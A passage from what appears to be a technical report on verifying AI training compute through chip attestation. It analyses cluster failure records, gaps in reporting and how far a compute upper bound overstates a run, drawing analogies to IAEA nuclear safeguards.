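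The regulation's predecessor required "conservative" estimates, defined as ensuring no underestimation. The European Commission's guidance document *Making conservative estimates for emissions in accordance with Article 70* (2013) relaxes this to estimates that equal or exceed the true figure 95% of the time. It also rejects a standard safety margin, because no single percentage would be conservative in every case. Underestimating one time in twenty may be acceptable across thousands of ordinary plants. For chips, the 95% figure would give little assurance, because it assumes that the missing hours resemble the recorded ones, and a developer can make them differ.

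### How nuclear inspectors treat missing material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert declared nuclear material to weapons. For each area of a plant, the expected stock is the opening stock plus what came in, minus what went out. The difference between the expected stock and the stock found there is called material unaccounted for. It should be zero where the material is in separate items, such as fuel assemblies. Plants that process powders, liquids or gases usually show some difference because no measurement is exact, and the IAEA tests whether measurement error can explain it.

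This leaves some room to hide a theft. The agency expects an uncertainty of about 1% (one standard deviation) in the accounts of a plutonium reprocessing plant, and treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. In a plant that handles 800 kilograms between inventories, 1% is 8 kilograms. The agency's glossary describes "diversion into material unaccounted for", in which someone removes material and relies on the uncertainty to hide the loss. Someone could similarly hide compute in a gap that the verifier charges at the average rate. But nuclear inspectors can estimate the usual size of their errors from past measurements, whereas a gap has no measurement.

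The agency also uses seals and cameras to maintain what it calls continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where material is and what has happened to it. A broken seal doesn't prove that material is missing, and inspectors can check by measuring the material again. A verifier can likewise recount chips, but it can't go back and measure the operations they performed last month.

Iran's centrifuges, which enrich uranium, are a closer parallel. In June 2022, Iran removed the monitoring equipment that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had installed under the 2015 nuclear deal. The IAEA (2025) reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about the production and stock of centrifuges, "which it will not be possible to restore".

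Inspectors lost more access after Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Reuters reported in November 2026 that Iran had still not let them return to those sites (*IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). In a June 2026 resolution, the IAEA's board noted that the agency could not draw a conclusion about previously declared material, including a large amount of highly enriched uranium (IAEA, 2026).

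The agency therefore responds to missing evidence by withholding its conclusion, without attributing a worst-case quantity to Iran. A compute verifier can always calculate an upper bound if it has a complete register of chips and their true peak rates. If it lost track of how many chips a developer had, as the agency did with centrifuges, it could no longer calculate that bound. A treaty could then treat refusal to cooperate as a violation, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests by analogy with nuclear non-proliferation. That would be reasonable for a developer that shuts inspectors out of a whole data centre, but not for one with a few broken boards.

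## What failure records say about gaps

How much the full-use charge burdens an honest developer depends on how much chip-time goes unreported in an ordinary run. The closest evidence is the failure data that companies and universities have published about their clusters. They collected it to keep jobs running, so a verifier has to convert it before it is much use for estimating gaps.

Suppose a chip fails at noon on Monday. The job stops, a spare server replaces the broken one, and training resumes from a checkpoint by 12:10. The broken server goes to a technician and comes back on Thursday. Operators usually publish the number of interruptions and the length of each stall, because those determine how fast the model gets trained. The verifier mostly needs to know how long each server was absent, because thousands of healthy chips can keep sending reports during the ten-minute stall, but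 the chips in the broken server may send nothing for three days.

### How often runs are interrupted

In the best-known case, Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 H100s over 54 days. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites an average of one interruption every 2.78 hours, or 466 in total. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) gives 419 unexpected interruptions for the same run. The other 47 were presumably planned interruptions, such as maintenance.

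Meta also studied 4 million jobs on its A100 research clusters, covering more than 150 million GPU-hours over 11 months. According to *SPARe* (2026), a paper on fault-tolerant training, the study confirmed that for jobs on more than 32 GPUs, the time between failures falls in proportion to the number of GPUs. *Fault-tolerant training*, a blog post by the cloud company Nebius, gives the study's averages as a failure every 7.9 hours on 1,024 GPUs, every 1.8 hours on 16,384 and every 14 minutes on 131,072. The last must be a projection, since the clusters had only about 24,000 GPUs between them. The averages for 16,384 and 131,072 GPUs fit proportional scaling, but the average for 1,024 doesn't. Scaling down from 16,384 would predict a failure every 29 hours.

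More recent records come from ByteDance and from a South Korean cluster of 504 B200s, the Nvidia chip generation after the H100. Wan and colleagues describe two ByteDance jobs on 9,600 GPUs. One lasted three months and had 175 incidents, including 20 restarts that engineers made on purpose to change code or data. The other lasted one month and had 125 incidents, including 31 such restarts. On the B200 cluster, Lablup counted 23 abnormal terminations in 1,294 hours of training on 60 servers.

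Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day for a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. The table converts the other records to the same unit, assuming eight GPUs per server.

| Cluster | Published figure | Interruptions per 1,000 servers per day |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 16,384 H100s | 466 in 54 days | 4.2 |
| Meta's A100 clusters | One every 1.8 hours on 16,384 GPUs | 6.5 |
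| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs | 2.3 per 1,000 servers per day | 2.3 |
| ByteDance, three-month job | 175 on 1,200 servers | 1.6 |
| ByteDance, one-month job | 125 on 1,200 servers | 3.5 |
| 504 B200s | 23 in 1,294 hours on 60 servers | 7.1 |

The highest rate is more than four times the lowest, partly because of differences in what counts as a failure. If the B200 cluster's operators had counted only the 17 failure events in their 55 days of monitoring data, its rate would be 4.9. Rates also change over time on the same machines. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (Arfeen, Gopireddy and colleagues, 2025) cites a sevenfold variation within one cluster of 16,000 A100s. A verifier therefore shouldn't apply the rate from one company's run to another's.

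### Where the 18 minutes come from

Salpekar and colleagues give a failure every 18 minutes for 100,000 GPUs, which is 80 a day, or 6.4 per 1,000 servers. This is much more frequent than at 32,000 GPUs, where their figure is 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. At that lower rate, the 12,500 servers holding 100,000 GPUs would have about 29 interruptions a day, or one every 50 minutes.

They don't explain the difference, and they call the 18 minutes an estimate in one place and production data in another. The most likely source is Meta's A100 study. Its projection of 14 minutes for 131,072 GPUs scales to 18 minutes for 100,000, and its rate of about 6.5 per 1,000 servers is nearly the same as the 6.4. The match could be a coincidence, but if the figure did come from that study, the jump reflects older clusters and doesn't show that chips fail more often in larger jobs.

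Network hardware is another possible explanation for the 18 minutes, because a 100,000-GPU cluster has to span several buildings. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication between GPUs, cites an estimate that link failures alone would stop a job of that size within half an hour, even if each link lasted five years on average. At that rate, 32,000 GPUs would have about 17 link failures a day. But Meta's job had about nine interruptions a day from all causes, and only 5.3% of them came from network switches or cables. So Meta's links must last far longer than five years, or its network must keep working through most link failures. In either case, the estimate can't explain the 18 minutes unless the connections between buildings are much less reliable than the rest.

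Llama 3's training had 419 unexpected interruptions, a rate that scales to one every 30 minutes on 100,000 GPUs, which is the figure Erben and colleagues use. The published evidence for a cluster of that size supports one interruption every 18 to 50 minutes.

### How long the whole job stops

Effective training time is the share of elapsed time in which a run makes lasting progress. Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs achieved 95 to 97%. It was interrupted about every 2.6 hours, so it lost roughly five to eight minutes per interruption. ByteDance's jobs achieved up to 97%. If the three-month job lost 3% of its time to its 175 incidents, it lost about 22 minutes per incident.

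The stalls on the B200 cluster were much longer. Lablup found a median downtime of 1.9 hours in the four cases where an automatic retry restored training, and 3.3 hours in the 17 cases where people restored it. The longest stall lasted 53 hours, and long stalls tended to begin at night or on weekends. The job needed 60 of the cluster's 63 servers, and operators often used the three spares for other work. When no spare is available, a failed server stalls all the others until it is repaired.

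Salpekar and colleagues estimated that restarting a training run on about 100,000 GPUs can stall it for up to ten minutes. They measured the steps of a restart at several scales. Without reserved spares, finding a replacement for failed hardware could take up to five minutes. Setting up the connections between GPUs took 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs but about 200 seconds on 98,000. The first training step after a restart could take several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds. If a failure comes every 18 minutes and each stall lasts ten, eight minutes are left for training, or 44% of the time.

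Their fault-tolerant scheme, in which one of 12 replicas drops out while the others continue, raises this to 80%. The whole job stops for three minutes, runs on 11 replicas for seven and runs on all 12 for the remaining eight:

(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 ≈ 80%

The paper prints the fraction as 11/18, which would give 68%. The 80% is calculated from an assumed 18-minute interval and a stall measured in a single test on 98,000 GPUs. In that test, the job stopped for about three minutes when a replica failed and for another 100 seconds when it rejoined. The total is closer to five minutes, which would give 72%. The engineers traced 90 seconds of the delay to a power-smoothing feature and a software bug, and the three-minute total seems to depend on their fixes for both working.

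Stalled chips still have power, and a stall doesn't prevent them from signing reports, so an effective training time of 44% doesn't mean that 56% of the chip-time is unattested. With meters, those reports would show that the chips did little or no work.

### How long a failed machine stays away

There is less data on absences. The best measurements come from Delta, a University of Illinois system with 448 A100s and 608 H100s. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that returning a failed server to service took an average of 0.88 hours for A100 servers and 2.2 hours for H100 servers. Most of that time was spent letting other jobs on the server finish and then rebooting it. Some outages last much longer, and the published version, *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025), describes one H100 memory error that kept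 a server out of service for 19 hours.

They calculated availability as

time between failures / (time between failures + repair time)

which gave 99.4% for the A100 servers and 99.3% for the H100 servers. That would put the missing time at 0.6 to 0.7%. However, they assumed that every critical GPU error takes its server out of service. They also report a total of 5,700 server-hours lost to GPU downtime. Delta's 106 A100 servers over 895 days and 152 H100 servers over 146 days come to about 2.8 million server-hours, so the loss was only 0.2%. The lower figure is probably closer to the truth, because it doesn't depend on that assumption.

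Most of Delta's repairs were reboots, and replacing a part takes longer. To simulate failures at Llama 3's rate, Arfeen and colleagues assumed that hardware repairs take three to five days and software repairs three hours. They suspected that hardware repairs take even longer when the parts are in high demand. *ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that 2 to 5% of servers have a hardware failure each month, or about 0.7 to 1.7 per 1,000 servers per day. This is lower than most of the interruption rates above, as expected, because software bugs and planned restarts can also stop a job.

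Operators also remove working servers. When one of ByteDance's jobs hangs and nobody can tell which server is responsible, the system removes the whole group that seems to contain the fault. Wan and colleagues give an example in which only one or two servers in a group of eight are faulty. In another case, the system removed six servers, and it took several days of stress tests to find the two with defective chips.

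Servers can be absent much more often than incident counts suggest, because one incident can remove several servers. ByteDance's system resolved 128 incidents in the three-month job by removing servers with an identified fault, and 15 by removing a suspect group. If each of the 128 removed one server and each of the 15 removed eight, 248 servers left the run in these 143 incidents. That is 2.3 departures per 1,000 servers per day, compared with 1.6 incidents per 1,000 servers per day for the job.

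On the B200 cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of all exclusions from the large training job. Lablup explains that operators kept suspect servers out by giving them small jobs of their own. One server was kept out this way for 793 hours of the 73-day period. It was still working during those hours, so its chips could have attested to other work instead of leaving a gap.

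A few bad servers can also cause many interruptions. At Meta, 37 of the interruptions on 32,000 GPUs were numerical errors, and engineers traced all of them to seven servers. Some of those investigations took several days. If a server stays in the cluster while engineers look for the fault, it can interrupt the run several times before they remove it.

### From failure rates to an unattested share

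Let r be the number of times a server drops out per day of service, and R the average number of days before it comes back. For every day in service, the server spends r × R days away, so the unattested share is

g = rR / (1 + rR)

This calculation assumes that a spare takes over each time, so the number of working servers stays constant, and that all the chips in an absent server are silent. At 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, the result is 0.23% if repairs take one day and 1.6% if they take seven. The table shows the same calculation for Llama 3's rate and for the rate implied by a failure every 18 minutes.

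| Interruptions per 1,000 servers per day | Away 2.2 hours | Away 1 day | Away 7 days | Never accounted for in a 60-day run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 (Meta, 32,000 GPUs) | 0.02% | 0.23% | 1.6% | 6.5% |
| 4.2 (Llama 3) | 0.04% | 0.42% | 2.9% | 11% |
| 6.4 (a failure every 18 minutes) | 0.06% | 0.64% | 4.3% | 16% |

The last column covers a developer who never proves what happened to a failed server, which leaves a gap of 30 days on average. The failure rate changes the result by a factor of less than three, and the length of the absence by a factor of about 300. A developer who wants few gaps should therefore focus more on quickly repairing failed servers or handing them over than on preventing failures.

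Most of these percentages are probably too high, because every interruption counts as a server going away. At Meta, 78% of the interruptions on 32,000 GPUs had hardware-related causes, and a reboot fixed many of the rest. If hardware faults took seven days and everything else took an hour, the 1.6% would fall to about 1.2%. Removing healthy servers along with faulty ones raises the figure.

The share of missing GPUs also depends on whether a failure silences one chip or the whole server. If 78% of Llama 3's unexpected interruptions each took out a single GPU for four days, about 0.15% of the GPUs would be missing on average. This roughly agrees with the simulation by Arfeen and colleagues, in which more than 0.1% of GPUs were down 81% of the time. If each failure also took out the other seven GPUs in the server, the share would be eight times as high, about 1.2%.

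A failed chip can also leave healthy ones idle. Arfeen and colleagues calculate that when training splits each layer of the model across 64 closely linked GPUs, failures in 0.1% of the GPUs can make 6% of a cluster unavailable. The healthy GPUs in that 6% can still sign reports, so they add to the gaps only if there is no proof that they were idle.

All of this assumes that the rest of the cluster keeps attesting while the job recovers. If every chip stopped attesting during recovery, the ten-minute stalls at 100,000 GPUs would leave 56% of the chip-time unattested. Under the fault-tolerant scheme, one replica in 12 would stop attesting for ten minutes in every 18, leaving 4.6% unattested. Both are far more than the 0.64% for broken servers that are away for a day at the same failure rate. To keep ordinary restarts from causing more gaps than broken hardware does, the attestation system has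 to run separately from the training job, and a reboot must not erase the chips' meter readings.

### What the records leave out

These records count events that stopped training, not lost attestation reports. A chip with a memory error may stop a job and still be able to sign reports. Of the 17 failure events on the B200 cluster, only four involved an unreachable server or a GPU that had lost its connection to its server. Conversely, if the link between the data centre and the verifier breaks, training continues and the break never appears in a failure log.

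The closest case to an attestation failure in these sources is a licensing problem. After Lablup's partners replaced some hardware, nobody renewed the GPU licences, so the new servers couldn't join the pool. Automatic retries failed for hours because the job couldn't get its 60 servers, although the hardware was presumably fine. An expired certificate could similarly keep working chips from attesting. The operators later switched to floating licences, which aren't tied to particular machines.

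Ordinary monitoring doesn't always identify the chip that failed, either. Of the 21 failures that Lablup examined server by server, 11 produced no error code from the GPU driver, which made it hard to locate the fault automatically. A developer may then be unable to tell the verifier which server to inspect.

Averages over single servers also leave out system-wide outages. Delta had eight of these in 855 days. Cui and colleagues attribute them to causes such as networks, file systems, maintenance and a tornado, and none to GPU errors. If each had lasted a day, the missing time would have been 0.9% of the period, several times the 0.2% lost to GPU downtime. An attestation service would have outages too. If it worked 99.9% of the time, up to 0.1% of every chip's time would be uncovered, rising to 1% if it worked 99% of the time, unless the chips had cumulative meters that kept counting.

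A developer could measure the real figure fairly easily by running attestation alongside an existing job for a few weeks and counting the reports that fail to arrive. But the result would cover only accidental gaps, not gaps a developer creates deliberately.

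## How far the bound overstates

If a run's records miss 1% of its chip-time, the upper bound rises by more than 1%, because the verifier counts the missing time at the peak rate and the rest at the metered rate. The overstatement ratio is the upper bound divided by the true number of operations, so a ratio of 1 means the bound is exact. At a ratio of 2, a run that used just over half of a compute threshold would appear to exceed it.

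### Deriving the ratio

Take a run whose registered chips all have the peak rate H, and let T be their total registered time. Gaps make up a share g of that time. During the other (1 − g)T, the chips worked at an average utilisation of u and performed (1 − g)T × u × H operations. With metered reports, the verifier counts those operations and adds gT × H for the gaps:

Upper bound = HT × [(1 − g)u + g]

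If the chips were in truth idle in every gap, the true total is HT × (1 − g)u. Dividing the bound by it gives

Ratio (metered) = 1 + g / ((1 − g)u)

With membership reports only, the verifier counts all of T at the peak rate, so the upper bound is HT and

Ratio (membership only) = 1 / ((1 − g)u)

The average u must count attested idle time as zero. In the four-chip example, six of the 40 chip-hours were gaps, and the chips averaged about 32% over the other 34 because chip D was idle for seven of them. The metered formula then gives 1.56, which matches the ratio of the upper bound (6.05 × 10¹⁹) to the lower bound (3.89 × 10¹⁹).

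The two figures always agree, because the lower bound counts every gap as idle. A verifier with metered reports can therefore calculate the most its upper bound could overstate the run's compute, without knowing what the silent chips did. With membership reports alone, the lower bound is zero, so the verifier can't put any limit on the overstatement.

Chips may also have worked during the gaps. If their average utilisation there was v, the true total is HT × [(1 − g)u + gv], and the ratios become

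Metered = [(1 − g)u + g] / [(1 − g)u + gv]

Membership only = 1 / [(1 − g)u + gv]

If the chips kept running at their usual rate during the gaps, v equals u, and the ratios simplify to 1 + g(1 − u)/u and 1/u. If they ran at the peak rate during the gaps, the metered ratio is 1. For gaps of the same length, the metered bound therefore overstates most for a developer whose chips failed, less for one whose network cable broke, and not at all for one who stopped the chips from attesting in order to run them at the peak rate.

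These formulas measure u against the peak rate that the verifier assumes, which may differ from the one the developer uses. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports 368 × 10¹² FLOP/s per H100 when training the DeepSeek-V3 model in FP8. That is 37% of the chip's FP16 peak but only 19% of its FP8 peak. With membership reports and no gaps, the bound would be 2.7 times the actual compute if the verifier assumed the FP16 rate and 5.4 times if it assumed the FP8 rate, but only the FP8 rate is safe to assume.

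### Scenarios at 40% utilisation

The table applies the formulas to Llama 3's 466 interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, and to a 100,000-GPU cluster that fails every 18 minutes. The ratios are calculated from assumed lengths of silence and the assumption that chips work at 40% of the charged peak whenever they report. Forty per cent is reasonable for a well-run job. In the 98,000-GPU test by Salpekar and colleagues, each H100 sustained about 450 × 10¹² FLOP/s between stalls, or 45% of its FP16 peak.

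| Silence | Unattested share | Metered, gaps idle | Metered, gaps worked at 40% | Membership only, gaps idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.5 |
| 16,384 GPUs: one 8-GPU server for a day per interruption | 0.4% | 1.01 | 1.01 | 2.5 |
| 16,384 GPUs: all chips for 10 minutes per interruption | 6.0% | 1.16 | 1.09 | 2.7 |
| 16,384 GPUs: all chips for an hour per interruption | 36% | 2.4 | 1.5 | 3.9 |
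| 100,000 GPUs: all chips for 3 minutes in every 18 | 17% | 1.5 | 1.25 | 3.0 |
| 100,000 GPUs: all chips for 10 minutes in every 18 | 56% | 4.1 | 1.8 | 5.6 |

The three-minute row is based on Meta's fault-tolerant scheme but leaves out the seven more minutes the failed replica takes to recover. Counting those minutes as silence for one replica in 12 raises the unattested share to 20% and the metered ratio to 1.6.

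### Silence from one server or from the whole job

A failed server that is offline for a day accounts for 11,520 chip-minutes of silence. Ten minutes of silence from all 16,384 chips accounts for 163,840 chip-minutes. The server could be offline for two weeks before its silence counted against the developer as much as those ten minutes.

The difference widens as clusters grow. If each server fails at a fixed rate and only the failed server stops attesting, the unattested share doesn't depend on the number of servers. But if every failure stops the whole job from attesting, doubling the number of servers doubles how often each chip stops attesting. A developer could find these job-wide gaps tolerable on a few hundred chips but unacceptable on 100,000.

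A stall adds almost nothing to the bound if the waiting chips keep sending metered reports. This is true even when the whole job stalls, as can happen on the B200 cluster that Lablup describes, where one slow server holds up all the others.

### The reporting interval

Reports arrive at intervals, so a gap between them can be longer than the outage that caused it. Suppose chips report at fixed times and a restart resets their counters to zero. The verifier doesn't know when the restart happened, so the gap runs from the last report before the failure to the first one after the restart. On average, this adds half a reporting interval to each end of the outage.

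The chips were working during that extra time. At 40% utilisation, each extra minute therefore raises the bound by only 0.6 minutes at the peak rate. For the Llama 3 scenario with ten minutes of idle silence from all chips, and with evenly spaced interruptions, the results are:

| Time between reports | Metered ratio |
|---|---|
| Continuous | 1.16 |
| 1 minute | 1.17 |
| 10 minutes | 1.25 |
| 1 hour | 1.73 |

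Real interruptions come at irregular times, and two that fall close together can share a gap. If interruptions came at random, the hourly figure would be about 1.6. Having each chip report as soon as it restarted would remove half of the extra time.

The reporting interval hardly matters when only the failed server stops reporting for a day, because an extra hour adds little to 24. Developers whose restarts reset every counter would gain much more from frequent reports, and more still from counters that survive a restart.

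### Dead chips and spares

The longer a dead chip stays on the register, the more the bound overstates the run's compute. In the Llama 3 scenario, one silent server per interruption adds 1% to the metered bound if each is missing for a day, 7% if each is missing for a week, and 28% if nobody ever accounts for them. The last figure assumes that failures are spread evenly over the run, so the average server is missing for 27 days.

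Spare chips can raise the bound more than broken ones. Cui and colleagues simulated an 800-GPU job with a 1% chance of a GPU failure each hour and a recovery time of 40 minutes, and found that it needed 160 spare GPUs to keep running. At 40% utilisation, the 800 working chips do as much computation as 320 chips at full use. Without proof that the 160 spares were idle, they would be counted at full use, adding 50% to the bound.

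### What meters are worth

Metered reports give a lower ratio than membership reports in every scenario, but the advantage shrinks as the gaps grow. With one server silent for a day per interruption, the bound from membership reports is about two and a half times as high as the bound from metered reports. At 100,000 GPUs with ten silent minutes in every 18, the membership bound is only 36% higher, because the verifier has no meter readings for most of the chip-time.

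Metered reports with gaps can give a looser bound than complete membership reports. The two ratios are equal when g/(1 − g) = 1 − u, so at 40% utilisation they are equal when 37.5% of the chip-time is unattested. The scenario with an hour of silence per interruption is close to this, at 36%.

The ratio of 1.00 for a run with no gaps assumes a perfect meter. Nvidia engineers built the nearest equivalent in use from counters already on the chip, as Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026) describe in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*. Their measure multiplies the share of clock cycles in which the chip's matrix units are active by the clock speed as a fraction of its maximum. The result approximates utilisation without any change to the training code.

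The overstatement can differ a good deal from what developers would expect for their own jobs. On one 288-GPU job, the training software reported 54% utilisation but the counters showed 26%, because the software used a formula that didn't fit the model's architecture. Based on the software's figure, a membership-only bound would be 1.8 times the true total, but it would actually be 3.9 times.

Chips multiply matrices in tiles of fixed size and pad the last tiles with zeros, so they execute more operations than the multiplication requires. For large matrices whose dimensions suited the hardware, Pedersen and colleagues measured an average excess of 2 to 3% and a maximum of about 9%. A counter that includes the padding therefore slightly overstates the useful work, even when no report is missing.

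The activity counter also works the same way in every number format. This is convenient for engineers who only want to know how busy a chip is, but a verifier has to convert activity into operations. Without evidence of the format, the verifier would have to multiply by the highest peak rate, which would bring back the overstatement from an unknown format even in fully metered time. A meter for compute verification therefore has to record operations, or at least activity in each format separately.

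If the rule counts only model operations, repeated work raises the ratio further. In the example from Scher and Thiergart, recomputation makes the executed total 1.5 times the declared one. A metered ratio of 1.16 against hardware operations would become 1.74 against model operations.

### Lost reports

Some reports will fail to arrive even when the chips and the job are healthy. If an interval needs valid reports at both ends, and each report is lost independently with probability q, the interval survives with probability (1 − q)². The verifier therefore charges a share

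1 − (1 − q)² = 2q − q² ≈ 2q

of the time. Losing 1% of the reports leaves about 2% of the chip-time unattested, because each lost report usually spoils the interval on either side of it.

The chips were working normally in these gaps, so the relevant ratio is 1 + g(1 − u)/u. At 40% utilisation this is about 1 + 3q, so losing 1% of the reports raises the bound by about 3%. Cumulative meters avoid even this increase, if the verifier doesn't require every report to meet its deadline.

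All chips may also lose the same report, as happens if the verifier's server misses a moment when they were all due to report. If each chip's own chance of losing a report stays the same, shared losses don't change the average charge, but they make it vary more. For 16,384 chips that report every ten minutes for 54 days, with 1% of reports lost, the standard deviation of the unattested share is about 0.002 percentage points if the losses are independent. If all chips lose the same reports, it is 128 times as large (the square root of 16,384), or about 0.22 percentage points.

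That is still small, because the run has 7,776 reporting intervals and the losses average out over them. Long outages are worse. If four runs in five lose nothing and the fifth loses a tenth of its records because the verifier's system fails for 5.4 days, the average unattested share is 2%, as with independent losses of 1%, and the average overstatement is again 3%. But the fifth developer's bound is 15% too high, while the other four are exact.

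Reports lost in a block leave less time unattested than the same number lost separately. A hundred consecutive lost reports from one chip affect 101 intervals, whereas a hundred isolated ones affect 200. An outage that loses 1% of all reports in one block therefore leaves only about 1% of the time unattested.

The 2q term can become large when a developer has many chips outside the run. For example, a company might train on 5,000 chips while 100,000 others attest to different work. If it loses 1% of its reports and has no other proof of what the 100,000 were doing, gaps cover about 2% of their time. The verifier counts those gaps as 2,000 chips running at the peak rate, which equals the compute of the 5,000 training chips at 40% utilisation. This doubles the bound, although almost none of the missing time comes from the run's own chips. A protected record of when each chip last changed jobs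 would prevent this if it goes back to before the lost report.

### Changing the utilisation

Erben and colleagues put the utilisation of language-model training at 20 to 60% in practice. The table shows the ratios recalculated across that range, with idle gaps included.

| Scenario | u = 0.2 | u = 0.4 | u = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metered, one server silent for a day | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Metered, all chips silent for 10 minutes | 1.32 | 1.16 | 1.11 |
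| Metered, all chips silent for an hour | 3.8 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Metered, 3 minutes in every 18 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Metered, 10 minutes in every 18 | 7.3 | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| Membership only, no gaps | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.7 |

When only failed servers stop reporting, the gaps add a negligible amount to the bound in every case, as long as the servers come back or reach a custodian within days. Reporting gaps shared across servers always add much more. For the same gaps, meters always give a tighter upper bound than membership reports.

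Whether poor metered records or complete membership records give the tighter bound depends more on utilisation. With an hour of shared silence per interruption, metered records give the tighter bound at 20% and 40% utilisation, but membership records do at 60%. The switch happens at about 44%, which is within the normal range for a large run.

The European Commission's 30% margin for compute estimates offers a rough standard for tolerable overstatement. It allows an overstatement ratio of up to 1.43 (1 divided by 0.7). A metered bound stays within that limit if no more than about 8% of the chip-time is unattested at 20% utilisation, 15% at 40%, or 20% at 60%. A bound based on membership reports alone can't meet the standard at any of these utilisation rates, since even a run with no gaps would need at least 70% utilisation.

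Recent records suggest that the lower end of the range deserves the most attention. Pedersen and colleagues found that training utilization on a group of large internal clusters at Nvidia averaged about 20% over two weeks, compared with the 35 to 50% they consider healthy. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a language model, gives an average of 21% for its main training phase and about 8% for a later one. With membership reports, the bound on the later phase would be 12.5 times its true compute. This would make little difference to the model's developer, whose whole run took 5.7 × 10²² FLOP, less than a hundredth of the EU threshold, but it could matter a great deal to a developer closer to the threshold.

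### A run at 13% utilisation

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has enough detail for a worked example. The company pretrained its Beam model on 6,144 GB300 GPUs for 21.9 days. The model uses 23.4 billion parameters for each token (P) and trained on 23.8 trillion tokens (D), so 6 × P × D gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ model operations. Pretraining did not use activation recomputation.

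If the chips ran at their 16-bit peak of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each for the whole period, they would perform 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations. A verifier with only membership reports would have to use this total as the bound, which is 7.8 times the true figure and would place a run that used a third of the EU threshold well above the threshold. If the verifier also had to assume FP4, the bound would be about 52 times the true figure.

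The chips therefore averaged about 13% of their peak over the 21.9 days. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 21% for steady training and 18% once slow restarts are included. After a typical restart, the job took 34 minutes to get back to 90% of its normal speed. Recoveries, lost work and 1.7 days in which the company used the cluster for other purposes account for most of the remaining difference. (The estimate of 3.3 × 10²⁴ leaves out training steps that the run lost when it fell back to a checkpoint, so the ratios would be somewhat lower against all hardware operations.)

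The run had 103 recoveries, with a median of 9.7 minutes to the first resumed step. The table shows how much each kind of unattested time would add to the true total if all the chips had meters and the verifier counted that time at the 16-bit peak. It uses the median recovery time as the average and assumes that each failure removes one four-GPU server.

| Unattested time | Compared with the run's chip-time | Added to the bound |
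|---|---|---|
| One server for a day after each failure | 0.3% | 2% |
| All chips during each recovery | 3.2% | 25% |
| The 1.7 days of other use | 7.8% | 61% |
| Spare GPUs in the same racks | 12.5% | 98% |

Recoveries take up about half as large a share of the time as in the ten-minute Llama 3 scenario. They still add 25% to the bound, compared with 16% in that scenario, because Beam's chips averaged far less than 40% of their peak.

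Reflection's pretraining run used 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack. The other eight ran lower-priority work and served as spares for failed ones. Across 96 racks, there were 768 spares. Counted at the peak rate for 21.9 days, they would add 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to the bound, about as many as the entire pretraining run performed. Reflection could tighten the bound far more by proving what the spares were doing than by eliminating every hardware failure.

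## Narrowing the bound with further evidence

The spare chips in Reflection's racks would roughly double the bound only because nobody has proved what they were doing. Proof could come from the chips, from instruments around them or from the training run itself. Each kind of evidence reduces the compute that the verifier must count for some gaps, but each also requires the verifier to trust something new.

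### Counters that survive a restart

Several of the gaps in earlier examples loosened the bound considerably because a restart had reset the chip's counter to zero. Suppose the chip instead keeps a cumulative operation counter in permanent memory and signs its value in every report. When the chip resumes reporting after a gap, the verifier subtracts the last reading before the gap from the first one after it to get the number of operations performed in between. This works regardless of why the chip stopped reporting or how many reports are missing.

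In the earlier example, a chip with a peak rate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s stops reporting for ten hours, so the full-use charge is 3.60 × 10¹⁹ operations. If the chip's counter reads 5.000 × 10²⁰ before the gap and 5.144 × 10²⁰ after it, the chip performed 1.44 × 10¹⁹ operations, and the verifier charges exactly that amount. If the chip was dead for all ten hours, the two readings match and the charge is zero.

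In the four-chip run, chip B's two silent hours would count as 2.9 × 10¹⁸ operations instead of 7.2 × 10¹⁸. The upper bound would fall from 6.05 × 10¹⁹ to 5.62 × 10¹⁹, and the lower bound would rise to 4.18 × 10¹⁹. The remaining gap would come entirely from the four hours after chip C failed.

The counter doesn't show which job the operations belonged to, so the verifier counts them all toward the run unless the chip also kept a protected record of any job changes.

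This adds the assumption that nobody can set the counter back, and a long gap in a chip's reports is the best time to try. O'Gara and colleagues warn that electronic safeguards may stop working when a chip has no power. They discuss remedies including a backup battery and an enclosure whose tiny manufacturing variations generate the chip's secret key. Opening the enclosure alters it, so the chip can no longer produce the key it needs to sign.

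The counter also has to be big enough. A 64-bit counter that records single operations returns to zero after about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations. A chip working at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would get there in just over five hours, and a Rubin at its dense FP4 peak in under nine minutes. If readings were further apart than this, the verifier couldn't tell how many times the counter had reset. Counting in units of a million operations would solve this.

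Shipped AI chips, such as the H100, have only unprotected counters. O'Gara and colleagues report an argument for metering clock cycles, because they are fairly easy to track and hard to tamper with. A protected cycle counter would tighten the bound, because the verifier could multiply the cycles in the gap by the most operations the chip can perform per cycle. This would account for any time when the clock was stopped or slow, but the verifier still wouldn't know the chip's utilisation or number format.

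### Signed clocks and reset counts

The Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs) in many servers already sign weaker evidence. Besides the measurement, a TPM quote contains the reading of a clock that advances only while the module has power, and a count of the module's resets. An AI chip that signed the same two values could prove how long it had been switched on.

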